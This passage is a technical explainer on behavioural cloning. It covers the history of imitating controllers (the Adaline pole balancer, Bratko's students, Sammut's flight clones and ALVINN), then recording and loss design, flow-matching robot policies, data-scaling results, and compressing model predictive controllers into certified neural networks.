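# Training a neural network to imitate a controller, and using the imitation to start reinforcement learning

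## What it means to copy a controller, and when it is worth doing

Behavioural cloning builds an automatic controller by imitation. An engineer records what a skilled person or an existing machine does in each situation, then trains a neural network to respond in the same way. The engineer doesn't have to write rules for the task or define a score for doing it well. The trained network can be used as it is, or as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to increase the numerical reward it receives for its actions.

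A pole hinged to a cart can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The cart runs along a short straight track, and the pole falls over if left alone. A motor can push the cart left or right, and the task is to keep the pole up without running off the end of the track. The *observation* is whatever the controller receives at a given moment, in this case four numbers for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The *action* is the controller's response, a push to the left or right. A *controller*, or *policy* in reinforcement learning, is any rule that turns observations into actions, whether it is a person's reflexes or one line of algebra.

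Every push affects how the cart and pole move, and so changes the next observation. Engineers call this *closed-loop* operation. Control differs in this way from a task like labelling photographs, where a wrong label doesn't affect which picture comes next.

Now suppose somebody has learned to balance the pole by hand. That person is the *teacher*. A recorded run, stored as pairs of observation and action, is a *demonstration*; ten seconds at fifty decisions a second gives five hundred pairs. The network trained on those pairs is the *clone*. Write oᵢ for a recorded observation, aᵢ for what the teacher did, and f(oᵢ; w) for the output of a network with adjustable weights w. Training searches for the weights that make the total error

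Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − f(oᵢ; w)‖²

as small as possible. (If the action is a plain choice between left and right, the usual aim is to make the teacher's choice as probable as possible.) This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that fits a network to labelled photographs. It uses no reward, and the teacher can go home once the recording is over.

In reinforcement learning, someone instead specifies a reward r, say 1 for each moment the pole is up and 0 once it has fallen. The algorithm then looks for weights that maximise the expected total r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H over the H decisions of a run, where H is called the *horizon*. The learner's own pushes produce the observations it trains on, so a learner that begins with random weights drops the pole many times before the rewards carry much information. In cloning, the teacher's pushes produce all the observations, which makes training far easier,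 but the clone's errors can compound once it is in control.

Instead of cloning an expert, one can interview the expert and program the answers, which is how people built expert systems. Another alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which means watching the expert to work out the goal and then searching for actions that serve it. If somebody swaps in a heavier pole, the goal stays the same, but the recorded pushes may now be wrong. However, many different goals could explain the same pushes, and one must still solve a control problem after choosing a goal. Cloning avoids both difficulties, but it doesn't identify what the pushes were for.

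### Where the idea came from

Cloning is nearly as old as trainable networks. Werbos's survey *Neurocontrol and Fuzzy Logic*, from about 1990, credits the engineer Bernard Widrow with the first clone, and Werbos's encyclopedia article *Neurocontrollers* (1999) calls it the first neural controller of any kind. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates his chapter with F. W. Smith, "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems", to 1964. Widrow's device was the Adaline, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

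According to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, the Adaline, a single artificial neuron, was trained to balance a pole using the same four numbers as a controller that was already balancing it. Training adjusted the neuron's weights until it gave the appropriate force. Tolat and Widrow later replaced the four numbers with pairs of 5 by 11 pixel images taken a tenth of a second apart, because a single image would have shown where the pole was but not how fast it was moving. A teacher supplied the force for each pair, and the training used only the force's direction. The neuron had 110 weights, one for each pixel. After 1,000 training cycles on 4,225 image pairs, its error had fallen to 3.4% and it could balance the pole.

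One neuron is enough for the pole and cart because, near the upright position, a weighted sum of the four numbers already gives a good controller, and an Adaline computes a weighted sum. Harder machines need larger networks, but the method is still to record pairs and fit a function to them.

Werbos called the method "supervised control" and said its aim was to "clone" a human expert. The British AI researcher Donald Michie introduced the current name, "behavioural cloning", in 1993. He and his colleagues mostly fitted decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, so the name has never implied a neural network.

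### Reasons to copy

Anyone who can supply the correct action for every situation already has a controller, but training a copy can still be useful. *Neurocontrollers* explains that the existing controller may be one unusual person or a very expensive computer program, and so too scarce, too costly or too slow to use where people want it.

Copying is most interesting when the skill is one its owner cannot explain. Werbos used the example of riding a bicycle. A machine programmed with the rules a rider gives would probably fall down a lot, because the rider's knowledge sits in parts of the brain that do not translate into words. A recording of the rider's movements avoids this problem. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) offers some evidence beyond this example. It recounts an earlier study in which Bratko and Tanja Urbančič asked crane operators to explain their technique,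 either for a novice or for a programmer. No program based on the explanations ever worked, but they were still useful as hints because they showed what the operators attended to, such as whether a swing was about to reach its peak.

Werbos still saw value in rules. People learn to touch-type by first following spoken rules about which finger goes where and then practicing, not by gradually getting faster at hunting and pecking. He thought the ideal system would combine what experts say with what they do, but that this was often too expensive to be worthwhile.

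Copying also lets a person teach a task that is too fast for people. The teacher works in a slowed-down simulation, and the clone then runs at full speed. *Neurocontrollers* gives an example from the National Aerospace Plane, an American project for an aircraft that could fly into orbit. The Air Force had told a small company, Accurate Automation Corporation, that just stabilising the craft took a controller costing millions of dollars. The company turned the project's own model of the vehicle into a video game, slowed down enough that a person might be able to fly it. Many people played, but only a few could stabilise and land the craft consistently, and the company trained a network on those few. The clone stabilised the simulated aircraft at electronic speed in all of the company's tests. The account doesn't give the number of players or tests, and it comes from an advocate of the technology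 describing a company that won contracts because of the result. It is decent evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often it does.

The same speed advantage applies when the teacher is a computer. Some controllers are accurate but need a machine too large or too expensive to put in every car or aircraft, and a small network trained on their outputs can replace them. Werbos expected special-purpose neural chips to make this attractive.

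Finally, a clone can be a starting point for further training. A learner that begins with random weights can settle on a mediocre strategy that no small change improves. Werbos therefore suggested that networks meant to outdo the expert might best begin as copies of the expert, where practical. By 1999 the advice was to clone the expert first and then train the clone with a method that optimises. *Neurocontrollers* says that a large nonlinear learner can never guarantee the best possible strategy, but that one can generally expect it to improve on the best of what went into its starting point. This was a practitioner's expectation, unsupported by a theorem.

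### Two students and a week of programming

Bratko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, tested whether people can write down how they perform a skill. He asked eight students to control a simulated pole and cart without telling them what it was. They saw four bars on a screen, labelled A, B, C and D, which showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. They could control only the direction of a constant force of 10 newtons. The cart weighed 1 kilogram and the pole 0.1 kilograms. Each trial began with the pole upright and the cart 2 metres from the centre, and the student had to bring the cart to the centre and keep it near there for two seconds.

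A trial failed if the cart went more than 2.4 metres from the centre, the pole leaned more than 45 degrees, or 15 seconds of simulated time ran out. The simulation ran at an eighth of real speed, so a full trial took two minutes. Each student had 150 trials.

Bratko then picked two students who had succeeded at least once and asked them to write their skill down as a program that computes a force from A, B, C and D. They could test it on the simulator as often as they liked. They wrote several programs, typically about 30 lines long, and refined them through many versions. None completed the task, but after about a week one came close. It moved the cart to the centre, then dropped the pole while trying to slow the cart down.

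A working controller for this machine can be written in one line. Standard control theory gives a weighted sum of the four numbers, and pushing in the direction of its sign about fifty times a second is enough. The students could not derive this controller because they did not know there was a pole. They could control the machine by hand, but they reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not aware of. They also complained that the program received only the current four values, while they had paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in the same direction.

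Later one of the two, Andrej Zalar, tried to clone his own behaviour. He recorded two new runs, one from each side of the track, and kept the first ten seconds of each, which gave him 999 pairs of observation and action. He then used a program called RETIS to fit regression trees, which are decision trees with a formula at the end of each branch. The recordings contained many small inconsistencies, so he had to prune the trees heavily to stop them from fitting the noise. With suitable settings he got many different controllers that worked. One of them just divided the track into three stretches and applied a different weighted sum of the four numbers in each.

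Some of this success must be due to Zalar's better circumstances rather than to cloning. When he recorded the new runs, he knew that he was balancing a pole, he was watching an animation instead of four bars, and he drove as tidily as he could because he meant the runs as a lesson. He had none of these advantages during the week of programming. Bratko also reports no success rates for the clones, and the whole comparison rests on one student's skill. The evidence that programming failed is stronger, because two people who had done the task, with a simulator and a week to work, could not explain how to do it.

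The clones worked, but they applied force differently from Zalar. He typically held the force in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the clone changed direction almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times his rate. Its motion looked more like the textbook controller's than like his. This mattered to Bratko because he wanted clones to explain a skill as well as reproduce it.

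He suspected that the numerical values were the problem, because a person watching a pole sees that it leans left and is coming back, without computing with its angular velocity. So he replaced every value in the recordings with its sign, added the direction of the previous push, and removed the moments at which nothing had changed, which left 400. A decision tree fitted to these gave a rule that anyone could follow. A person pushing left keeps pushing left as long as the pole is turning left. If the pole leans left but is turning back, they keep pushing left until about the moment it comes upright. The rule for pushing right is the mirror image.

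The cart does not appear in this rule. The pole rocks from side to side, and the operator steers the cart by making the rocking lopsided. If the leftward push begins early, when the pole has come back to 40% of its last rightward lean, and the rightward push begins only when the pole is upright, the cart accelerates to the right. Bratko worked out by experiment when to accelerate the cart in each direction, so the finished controller was partly learned and partly made by hand. It was far from optimal, but its motion looked very much like Zalar's, and it tolerated changes in the starting position and in the machine.

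By then Bratko and other researchers had cloned pilots, crane operators and operators of electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks. Bratko reports successful clones in all these domains, sometimes better than their teachers. But he also reports that no method had a high probability of producing a good clone from a given set of recordings, and that successful clones often failed when the task changed slightly.

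### Copying on a large scale

The most widely used clones today are language models. In the first and longest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next piece of human-written text. This is cloning with the writers as teachers, the text so far as the observation, and the next piece as the action. Most general-purpose robot models also start from demonstrations, typically recorded while a person steers the robot by remote control. Many of these models are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In both cases, reinforcement learning often follows, for the reason Werbos gave in 1990.

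### When copying is the wrong choice

Cloning needs a teacher who can do the task with the controls and information that the clone will have. *Neurocontrollers* recommends finding out early whether such a teacher exists, by letting a person drive a new robot remotely before anyone builds an automatic controller for it. If the person cannot learn to drive it, the robot may need a new design. Slowing down a simulation sometimes lets a few people do a task that nobody could do at full speed, as with the aerospace plane, but it does not help when the difficulty is unrelated to speed.

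Copying a controller is also unnecessary when failure does no harm and success is easy to score. In the pole-and-cart problem, for example, a simulated pole can fall a million times without damaging anything, the reward is obvious, and reinforcement learning can find a controller without a teacher. Werbos noted that the most popular reinforcement learner of his day worked well on robots and autonomous vehicles but became very slow once a problem had ten to a hundred variables, because one overall score does not show which of many actions earned it. Later algorithms can handle far more variables, but they still have to fail in order to learn, which is expensive on a real aircraft or robot. Demonstrations are most useful when each trial is expensive or when an untrained controller would almost never reach the reward by luck.

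A clone also tends to copy its teacher's faults. The training error above measures only how far the clone's actions differ from the recorded ones, so a driver who brakes late will tend to produce a clone that brakes late. This may be acceptable if reinforcement learning comes next and its reward penalises late braking. If the clone will be used on the road without further training, the engineer needs a better driver to copy, or a controller designed from the physics of the car.

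## Recording a human operator and training the network

Even with a capable operator, the engineer must decide what to record, match each action to whatever prompted it, choose the network's inputs and the error it will minimise, and set aside some runs for testing. Mistakes in the recording are serious because the network is trained as if the recording were correct.

### Logging ninety flights

In "Learning to Fly", a 1992 experiment, Claude Sammut and three colleagues had to solve most of these problems by hand. They fitted decision trees, but a neural network would have needed much the same recording. Bain and Sammut (2001) describe the procedure in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*.

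The team modified a flight simulator so that it logged an entry whenever the pilot changed a control. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back towards the runway, lined up, descended and landed. One flight could produce 1,000 entries, and the whole log held about 90,000. Each entry recorded the aircraft's angles and how fast they were changing, its airspeed, climb rate and position, and the settings of the elevator (which pitches the nose), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps.

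A log like this pairs actions with the wrong observations. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden, so the state of the aircraft when the stick moves is not the state the pilot reacted to. Nobody can recover the true stimulus, and pilots often act in anticipation, so the team approximated it. The simulator kept its recent states in a buffer and logged each action with the state from a fixed time earlier.

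The clone then needs the same delay when it flies, or it will move the stick sooner than the pilot would have. A separate buffer therefore delayed the autopilot's outputs before they reached the controls, and another averaged them so that the controls did not jump. One take-off rule depended on the delay. It pulled the stick back until the nose's elevation reached 4, but the nose kept rising during the delay and usually reached 11, close to the pilot's usual result. Isaac and Sammut later improved their own flying clones in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* by compensating for reaction times and for the pilot's anticipation of the next goal.

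Each time the operator pushed the stick out and back, the log also recorded many small intermediate values. These would have far outnumbered the other values, so a filter kept only the steady points and the extremes.

The team trained on one pilot's data at a time, because people fly the same plan differently. One pilot holds altitude with the throttle and another with the elevator. They also cut every flight into seven stages and fitted a separate tree for each of the four controls in each stage, or 28 trees per pilot. Handwritten code decided when one stage ended and the next began, which helped a lot because the clone never had to learn which manoeuvre came next. The autopilots flew the plan very smoothly, but a clone could fail entirely in situations outside the range of its recordings.

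### A driver who never drifts off the road

Good teachers make that last problem worse because they rarely get into trouble. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this with ALVINN, a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the network, which was tiny by current standards, with about 5,000 weights. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five hidden units, which fed 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

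He first trained it on 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took six hours to generate. The network failed when the test road curved more sharply than the artificial ones. So he trained the network while a person drove the van, with the current image as input and the driver's steering as the target.

This raised two difficulties. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back to it. A long straight stretch also produced so many similar images that the network would lose its ability to steer through bends.

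To give the network examples of recoveries the driver had not performed, Pomerleau used software to shift each image sideways. This made 14 more images, seven in each direction in steps of 25 centimetres, with nearby road moved further than distant road to keep the perspective right. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau computes the steering label for each new image by finding the point a fixed distance ahead that the driver was steering towards, then working out the steering needed to reach that point from the shifted position. If the point is 20 metres away and the shifted image puts the van 1 metre too far to the right, the new label aims about 3 degrees further left than the driver did.

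The trick works because the correct action off-centre can be calculated from the correct action in the centre. Few tasks allow this. For example, no simple formula gives the correct hand movement for a nut that has slipped sideways in a robot's gripper.

Pomerleau kept a training set of 200 images so that the network would not forget how to steer through bends. Each new camera image and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 old ones, the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The random removals gradually cleared out the driver's momentary mistakes. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van by itself at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not trained on.

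The choice of inputs caused a subtler failure. Pomerleau trained one network on a faint dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well until he turned the van round, which put the ditch on the left. It then swerved from side to side, because its hidden units had come to rely on the ditch. A network will use any input that correlates with the teacher's actions, whether or not the teacher paid attention to it.

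This is one reason to be careful about adding inputs. A controller sometimes needs past inputs, as the pole balancer in the previous section needed two images to detect which way the pole was moving. But longer histories contain more accidental cues. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that most such robot models still use only input from the current moment, partly because of this risk and partly because long histories are slow to process.

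### Squared error and the tree in the road

The number that training makes smaller is called the loss. The one in the previous section was squared error, ‖aᵢ − f(oᵢ; w)‖² added up over the recorded pairs. The main alternative has the network output a probability distribution over actions, p(a | o; w), and rewards it for giving high probability to what the teacher did. For N recorded pairs, this loss is the negative log-likelihood:

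L(w) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | oᵢ; w)

The two losses have the same minimum if the distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on f(o; w). Their minima may differ if the distribution can take other shapes.

Suppose a tree stands in the way, and the teacher steers 10 degrees left (−10) half the time and 10 degrees right (+10) the other half. If the network must give one answer c, its average squared error is

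½(c + 10)² + ½(c − 10)² = c² + 100

The mean squared error is smallest at c = 0, which steers straight into the tree. Always steering right would be safe, but its error is 200, twice as large. More demonstrations don't help, because the average of −10 and +10 is still 0. Using absolute error doesn't solve the problem either, because every c between −10 and +10 has the same average error of 10.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, list three reasons why the same observation may be recorded with different actions: teachers may have different styles, several actions may be equally good, or the action may depend on something missing from the observation. A missing input is worth checking for first. For example, a driver who turns left at a junction on Monday and right on Tuesday may have been going to different places, and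 recording the destination would remove the conflict.

### Outputs that can hold more than one answer

ALVINN already had a partial solution to the problem of averaging left and right turns. Its training target was a hill of activity across the 30 output units, with height exp(−d²/10) at a distance of d units from the correct direction. The software found the most active unit and steered toward the centre of the hill around it. If the driver had gone left and right equally often, the outputs would have averaged to two half-height hills, and the software would have picked one of them. The early vision-language-action models RT-2 and OpenVLA similarly divide each dimension of movement into bins and predict a bin the way a language model predicts a word.

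A *mixture* output keeps the action continuous. The network produces several bell curves, each with a centre μ, a width σ and a weight π, and their weighted sum is the distribution:

p(a | o) = Σₖ πₖ(o) · N(a; μₖ(o), σₖ²(o))

In the tree example, the best single bell curve is centred on 0 with a width of 10, and its loss is 3.72. Two curves of width 1, centred on −10 and +10, reduce the loss to 1.61 and give the tree almost no probability. The curves in a mixture need a minimum width, because a curve centred exactly on a repeated action could otherwise narrow without limit and drive the loss towards minus infinity. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a mixture of five curves with a minimum width of 0.0001.

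*Diffusion* and *flow-matching* outputs avoid fixing the number of curves in advance. Both start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. A diffusion network learns to remove noise a little at a time. Flow matching is easier to write down, and Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, give the standard recipe. Take a recorded action a₁, draw random noise a₀, pick a time τ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

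a_τ = (1 − τ)a₀ + τa₁

The network v receives this mixture, the time and the observation, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action by minimising

E‖v(a_τ, τ, o) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

To act, the controller draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

This training also uses squared error, but the controller avoids the tree because the network also receives the partly formed action. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 1 and the halfway point is 5.3. A recorded action of +10 would require noise of 0.6, which is ordinary, while −10 would require noise of 20.6, which practically never happens. The network is therefore averaging over almost only the +10 case, and the controller continues to +10. In this example, positive noise ends at +10 and negative noise at −10, so the random starting noise determines the action.

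Real networks do not separate the choices cleanly. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated choices. The map must either switch sharply between them or send some of the noise to actions in between, which are the dangerous ones in the tree example.

### Committing to a plan for a moment

Sampling creates a new problem, because a controller that decides fifty times a second could choose left and then right a fiftieth of a second later. Many robot clones therefore predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁, and carry out some or all of it before predicting again. The robot keeps to one choice while it carries out the chunk, but it can't react to anything new until the next prediction.

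Chunks also let a slow network control a fast robot. According to published timings collected by Kadam and Parsa, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) takes 63.9 milliseconds to produce 16 actions, which the robot carries out at 120 per second. If the robot waits for each chunk, it stops between chunks. If the network computes the next chunk while the robot moves, the new chunk may not match the old one, and the robot jerks. The Real-Time Chunking method (2025) keeps the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation and makes the rest of the new chunk continue smoothly from them.

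According to the same survey, flow matching with chunks is the default in leading robot models, including π0.5 and SmolVLA from 2025 and π0.7 and Qwen-VLA from 2026. Plain regression is still used, though. OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 revision of OpenVLA, predicts whole chunks in one pass and trains on absolute error. Together, these changes raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1% and made it 26 times as fast.

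That result suggests that teachers may not often face choices like the one in the tree example, since regression should do badly if they did. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this directly by training regression and flow matching with identical networks on 28 benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful, all of which demanded high precision. They argue that earlier comparisons had given the generative methods better networks.

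Even on the precise tasks, flow matching's advantage did not come mainly from many-valued actions. When Pan and colleagues replaced the flow controller's random choice with the average of 64 choices, success on a tool-hanging task fell only from 80% to 76%. It should have fallen much further if the choices had been as different as steering left or right of a tree. They also recorded new demonstrations from a teacher with no randomness, and flow matching still beat regression, 72% to 64%. A simple network that makes a guess and then refines it once, with noise added during training, did about as well as flow matching. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to refine an answer in steps.

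The forks are probably missing because two recordings almost never contain the same camera image, so the network can learn "left" for one image and "right" for a slightly different one without having to average them. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) makes the same point about training data and adds that the resulting clones often keep only one way of acting in each situation. This hardly matters if the clone only has to succeed, but it is a problem if a later procedure needs several options to choose from.

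Some data do contain two different actions for the same situation, and Pan and colleagues confirm that regression then predicts something in between. In city driving without a given route, a basic diffusion clone could represent both turns but drove inconsistently, so *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) adds a regression target during training to make it steadier. Jia and colleagues instead vary the noise, using more where paths branch and less where there is one sensible path. On real robots, this improved average success by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut computing delay by 83.20%. For a new project, regression with chunks is a reasonable first attempt, and a generative output is worth using if the task needs fine precision or the clone starts choosing actions that fall between two valid ones.

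### How many demonstrations

The amount of demonstration data a clone needs depends mostly on how much its surroundings will vary. ALVINN needed five minutes of human driving to learn one kind of road. ACT, the 2023 system that introduced action chunks, learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations each, whereas π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of data covering many tasks and robots.

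*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful measurements for a single task. The researchers recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots, all in unfamiliar places or with unfamiliar objects. The variety of places and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. When they recorded in 8, 16 and 32 places, each with its own object, performance stopped improving at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per place.

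They recommend recording in 32 places, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per object. Four people collected enough data for two new tasks in one afternoon, and the clones folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%, in places that were not in the training data. Gaining the last few per cent takes much more data. From their fitted curve, they predicted that a near-perfect score on placing a computer mouse would take 1,191 places, but they did not test this.

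These numbers assume a network already trained to process images. The water-pouring clone scored 0.90 out of 1 when its vision network was pretrained on other pictures and then adjusted to the task, but only 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch. Anyone without a pretrained vision network will probably need far more data.

Variety also matters in larger collections. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment that held the amount of data fixed and varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations. Precision seems to be a separate problem. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that a robot can cope with many new scenes and still lack the accuracy for a tight fit, because that accuracy depends on different data. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports that, even within one setting, success in simulated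 tests sometimes fell as the number of demonstrations grew, perhaps because the larger sets contained more varied movements.

### Whether to mix teachers

Sammut's team kept each pilot's recordings separate in 1992, and Guo and colleagues have now measured how much mixing recordings from different operators harms the clones. They used recordings from two experienced and two inexperienced robot operators on simulated tasks, and asked how many demonstrations each group needed for its clones to reach the same success rate.

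In a task of placing a square nut on a rod within 25 seconds, the inexperienced pair needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations as the experienced pair, or 62 for every 40. Most of this difference was due to slowness, since the ratio fell to 1.11 with 100 seconds allowed. Slowness explains much less of the difference in a task of moving a can between bins, where more time lowered the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61.

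In the nut task, a set drawn half from experienced and half from inexperienced operators needed about 55 demonstrations to match 40 from experienced operators alone. If mixing hadn't made the demonstrations less useful, it would have needed 1.22 times as many, or about 49, so mixing raised the number needed by 13%. Extra time didn't remove this penalty, and neither did drawing every demonstration equally often in training. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, clones trained on the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, against 52% for the inexperienced operators alone and 57% for the experienced ones. Even the two experienced operators' demonstrations produced worse clones together than separately, for the same number of demonstrations.

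This is probably because operators who move at different speeds give different actions for the same observation. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks and four people, so the 13% shouldn't be assumed to hold for other robots. But the direction of the effect fits the older practice and suggests that consistency is worth the effort when a team plans a new recording.

Existing demonstrations from inexperienced operators are worth using. Guo and colleagues found that adding an equal number of them to an experienced set improved the clones at all four sizes they tried. Paying for new ones rarely makes sense, because the inexperienced operators also took 1.93 times as long per demonstration. A set built from their work would be cheaper only if they earned less than a third of the experienced operators' hourly pay. A team with demonstrations of mixed quality can also give the network information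 about each recorded episode as an extra input. Kadam and Parsa report that π0.7 receives such information, so that poorer demonstrations improve its performance instead of reducing it.

### Holding out whole runs

Before training, the engineer should set aside some complete runs to test the network on demonstrations it hasn't seen. At fifty decisions a second, neighbouring pairs are nearly identical, so if the engineer holds out random pairs instead, the network will have trained on almost the same moments and its error will look too low. To test whether the clone copes with new places or objects, the engineer must also hold out every run recorded in certain places or with certain objects.

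A low error on held-out runs is weak evidence of good control. Lin and colleagues found that held-out error often didn't track performance on the real robot. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, regression and flow matching had the same held-out error on tasks where flow matching succeeded more often. Measuring this error can reveal a broken recording or a network that has memorised its data, but finding out which of two clones is better requires a trial with each in control.

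Such trials also need care. Guo and colleagues started every clone from the same 100 situations and recorded when each success came, so they could see that many runs counted as failures at 25 seconds succeeded later. Lin and colleagues had people score the robots, so they tested several clones together and chose at random which one ran next, to limit the tester's bias. Sammut's team used trials to set the size of their decision trees. They pruned the trees a little further each time and flew the result in the simulator, until the autopilot could no longer control the plane.

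## Copying an automatic controller

Many of the difficulties in the previous section arose because the teacher was a person. People react late, act inconsistently and must be paid for their time. A program usually gives the same action for the same state, and it can give an action for any state, including those a competent operator would never reach. The engineer can therefore choose the training states, for example by laying out a grid, drawing them at random, or sampling more densely where the best action changes quickly. The engineer can also query the program for the right action in states that the clone reaches through its own mistakes, as a later section explains.

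In an early comparison using the pole and cart, Guez and Selinsky trained networks on data from four sources: a linear control law, a nonlinear one, a person, and the same kind of human data after filtering (*A trainable neuromorphic controller*, 1988). Their companion paper, *A neuromorphic controller with a human teacher* (1988), reports that filtering the person's data with a dynamic model of the teacher significantly improved the network. Data from the control laws didn't need filtering, but someone had to derive the laws first.

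### Replacing an optimiser with a network

Model predictive control, or MPC, is a common example of a good controller that may be too slow for the machine that has to run it. It chooses actions by planning. At every step it takes the current state x₀ and a mathematical model of the machine, and searches for the inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimise a cost such as

Σₖ (xₖᵀQxₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ)

Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for using the controls. The plan must also stay within limits, such as the end of the track or the strength of the motor. The controller applies only u₀, measures the new state and plans again.

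To copy the controller, an engineer solves this problem offline for many states and fits a network to the pairs of state and first input. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, did this for a simulated pole and cart. With a linear model, the exact solution divides the possible states into regions, and within each region the best input is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The solution can be computed in advance, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. Planning ten steps ahead for the pole and cart required 1,638 regions and 444.7 kilobytes.

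Networks suit this problem because those built from rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, also compute a patchwork. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and a large enough network can match the exact solution. Karg and Lucia trained a small one, with six layers of ten units, on 88,341 samples from runs of the exact controller. It needed 4.77 kilobytes of memory, about 1% of what the original needed, and took 3.8% longer on average to bring the pole and cart to rest. A cheap microcontroller computed each action in 3.8 milliseconds, and the controller only had to act every 100 milliseconds.

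The copy was slightly less safe than the exact controller, staying within the limits from 95.1% as many starting states. A network with a single layer of 120 units took 6% longer to settle despite using slightly more memory, so the extra depth was useful.

### How much error is safe

Even if the network's average error is low, one bad action near a limit can be enough to push the machine past it. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that small copying errors alone guarantee neither that the machine stays within its limits nor that it settles at its target. A guarantee requires a bound on the largest error and a teacher designed to tolerate an error of that size.

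A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target doubles at every step unless the controller acts, so that x becomes 2x + u. The teacher uses u = −1.5x, which halves the deviation instead. If the clone's action is off by an amount d, the next deviation is 0.5x + d. When d is never larger than η, the clone's run can differ from the teacher's by at most

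η + 0.5η + 0.25η + … = 2η

So if the teacher stays at least 2η inside the real limits, the clone stays inside them too. The clone also ends up within 2η of the target, though not necessarily on it.

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues applied this idea to a simulated chemical reactor, where the controller sets the coolant flow. They chose η = 0.0051 and redesigned the MPC to tolerate errors up to that size by making it plan within tighter limits. The limits tighten further along the plan because errors have longer to accumulate. With their values, the last step of a 180-step plan has to stay within about 73% of the real limits, so the guarantee leaves the controller less freedom.

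They then sampled the MPC on a fine grid, which gave 1.6 million usable examples, and trained a network with about a hundred hidden units. The network took 3 milliseconds to run, whereas solving the optimisation had taken 0.71 seconds on average, longer than the reactor model's 0.1-second time step.

Training does not guarantee that the largest error is below η, so Hertneck and colleagues tested it. They started 34,980 simulated runs from random states and passed a run only if the network stayed within η of the MPC at every step, until the reactor was close enough to its target for a simple controller to take over. The pass rate was 99.87%. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin to subtract for having tested only p runs, if the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most δ:

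√(ln(2/δ) / 2p) = √(ln 200 / 69,960) ≈ 0.0087

Subtracting this from 0.9987 leaves 0.99. They could therefore say, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of random starts lead to a stable run within the limits. This still allows up to 1% of starts to fail, and it assumes that the model of the reactor is right. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The grid would also be impractical for larger problems. The reactor has two state variables, but the pole and cart have four, and an equally fine grid over those four would have more than six trillion points.

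Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) follow the same recipe in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. They fix the permitted error in advance, tighten the limits, and alternate between training and testing until the network passes. Other methods avoid the statistical test. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes one that computes a bound on the worst-case difference between the network and the MPC. Another leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output, by choosing the nearest action that keeps the machine in a region from which it can always stay within its limits. This correction is a small optimisation, so it loses some of the network's speed advantage. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* also notes that staying within the limits does not by itself make the machine settle.

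Networks with these guarantees have begun to run on hardware. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) reports a network that was trained to imitate an MPC steering controller, has a mathematical certificate of stability, and runs on an experimental vehicle.

### Compressing a collision-avoidance table

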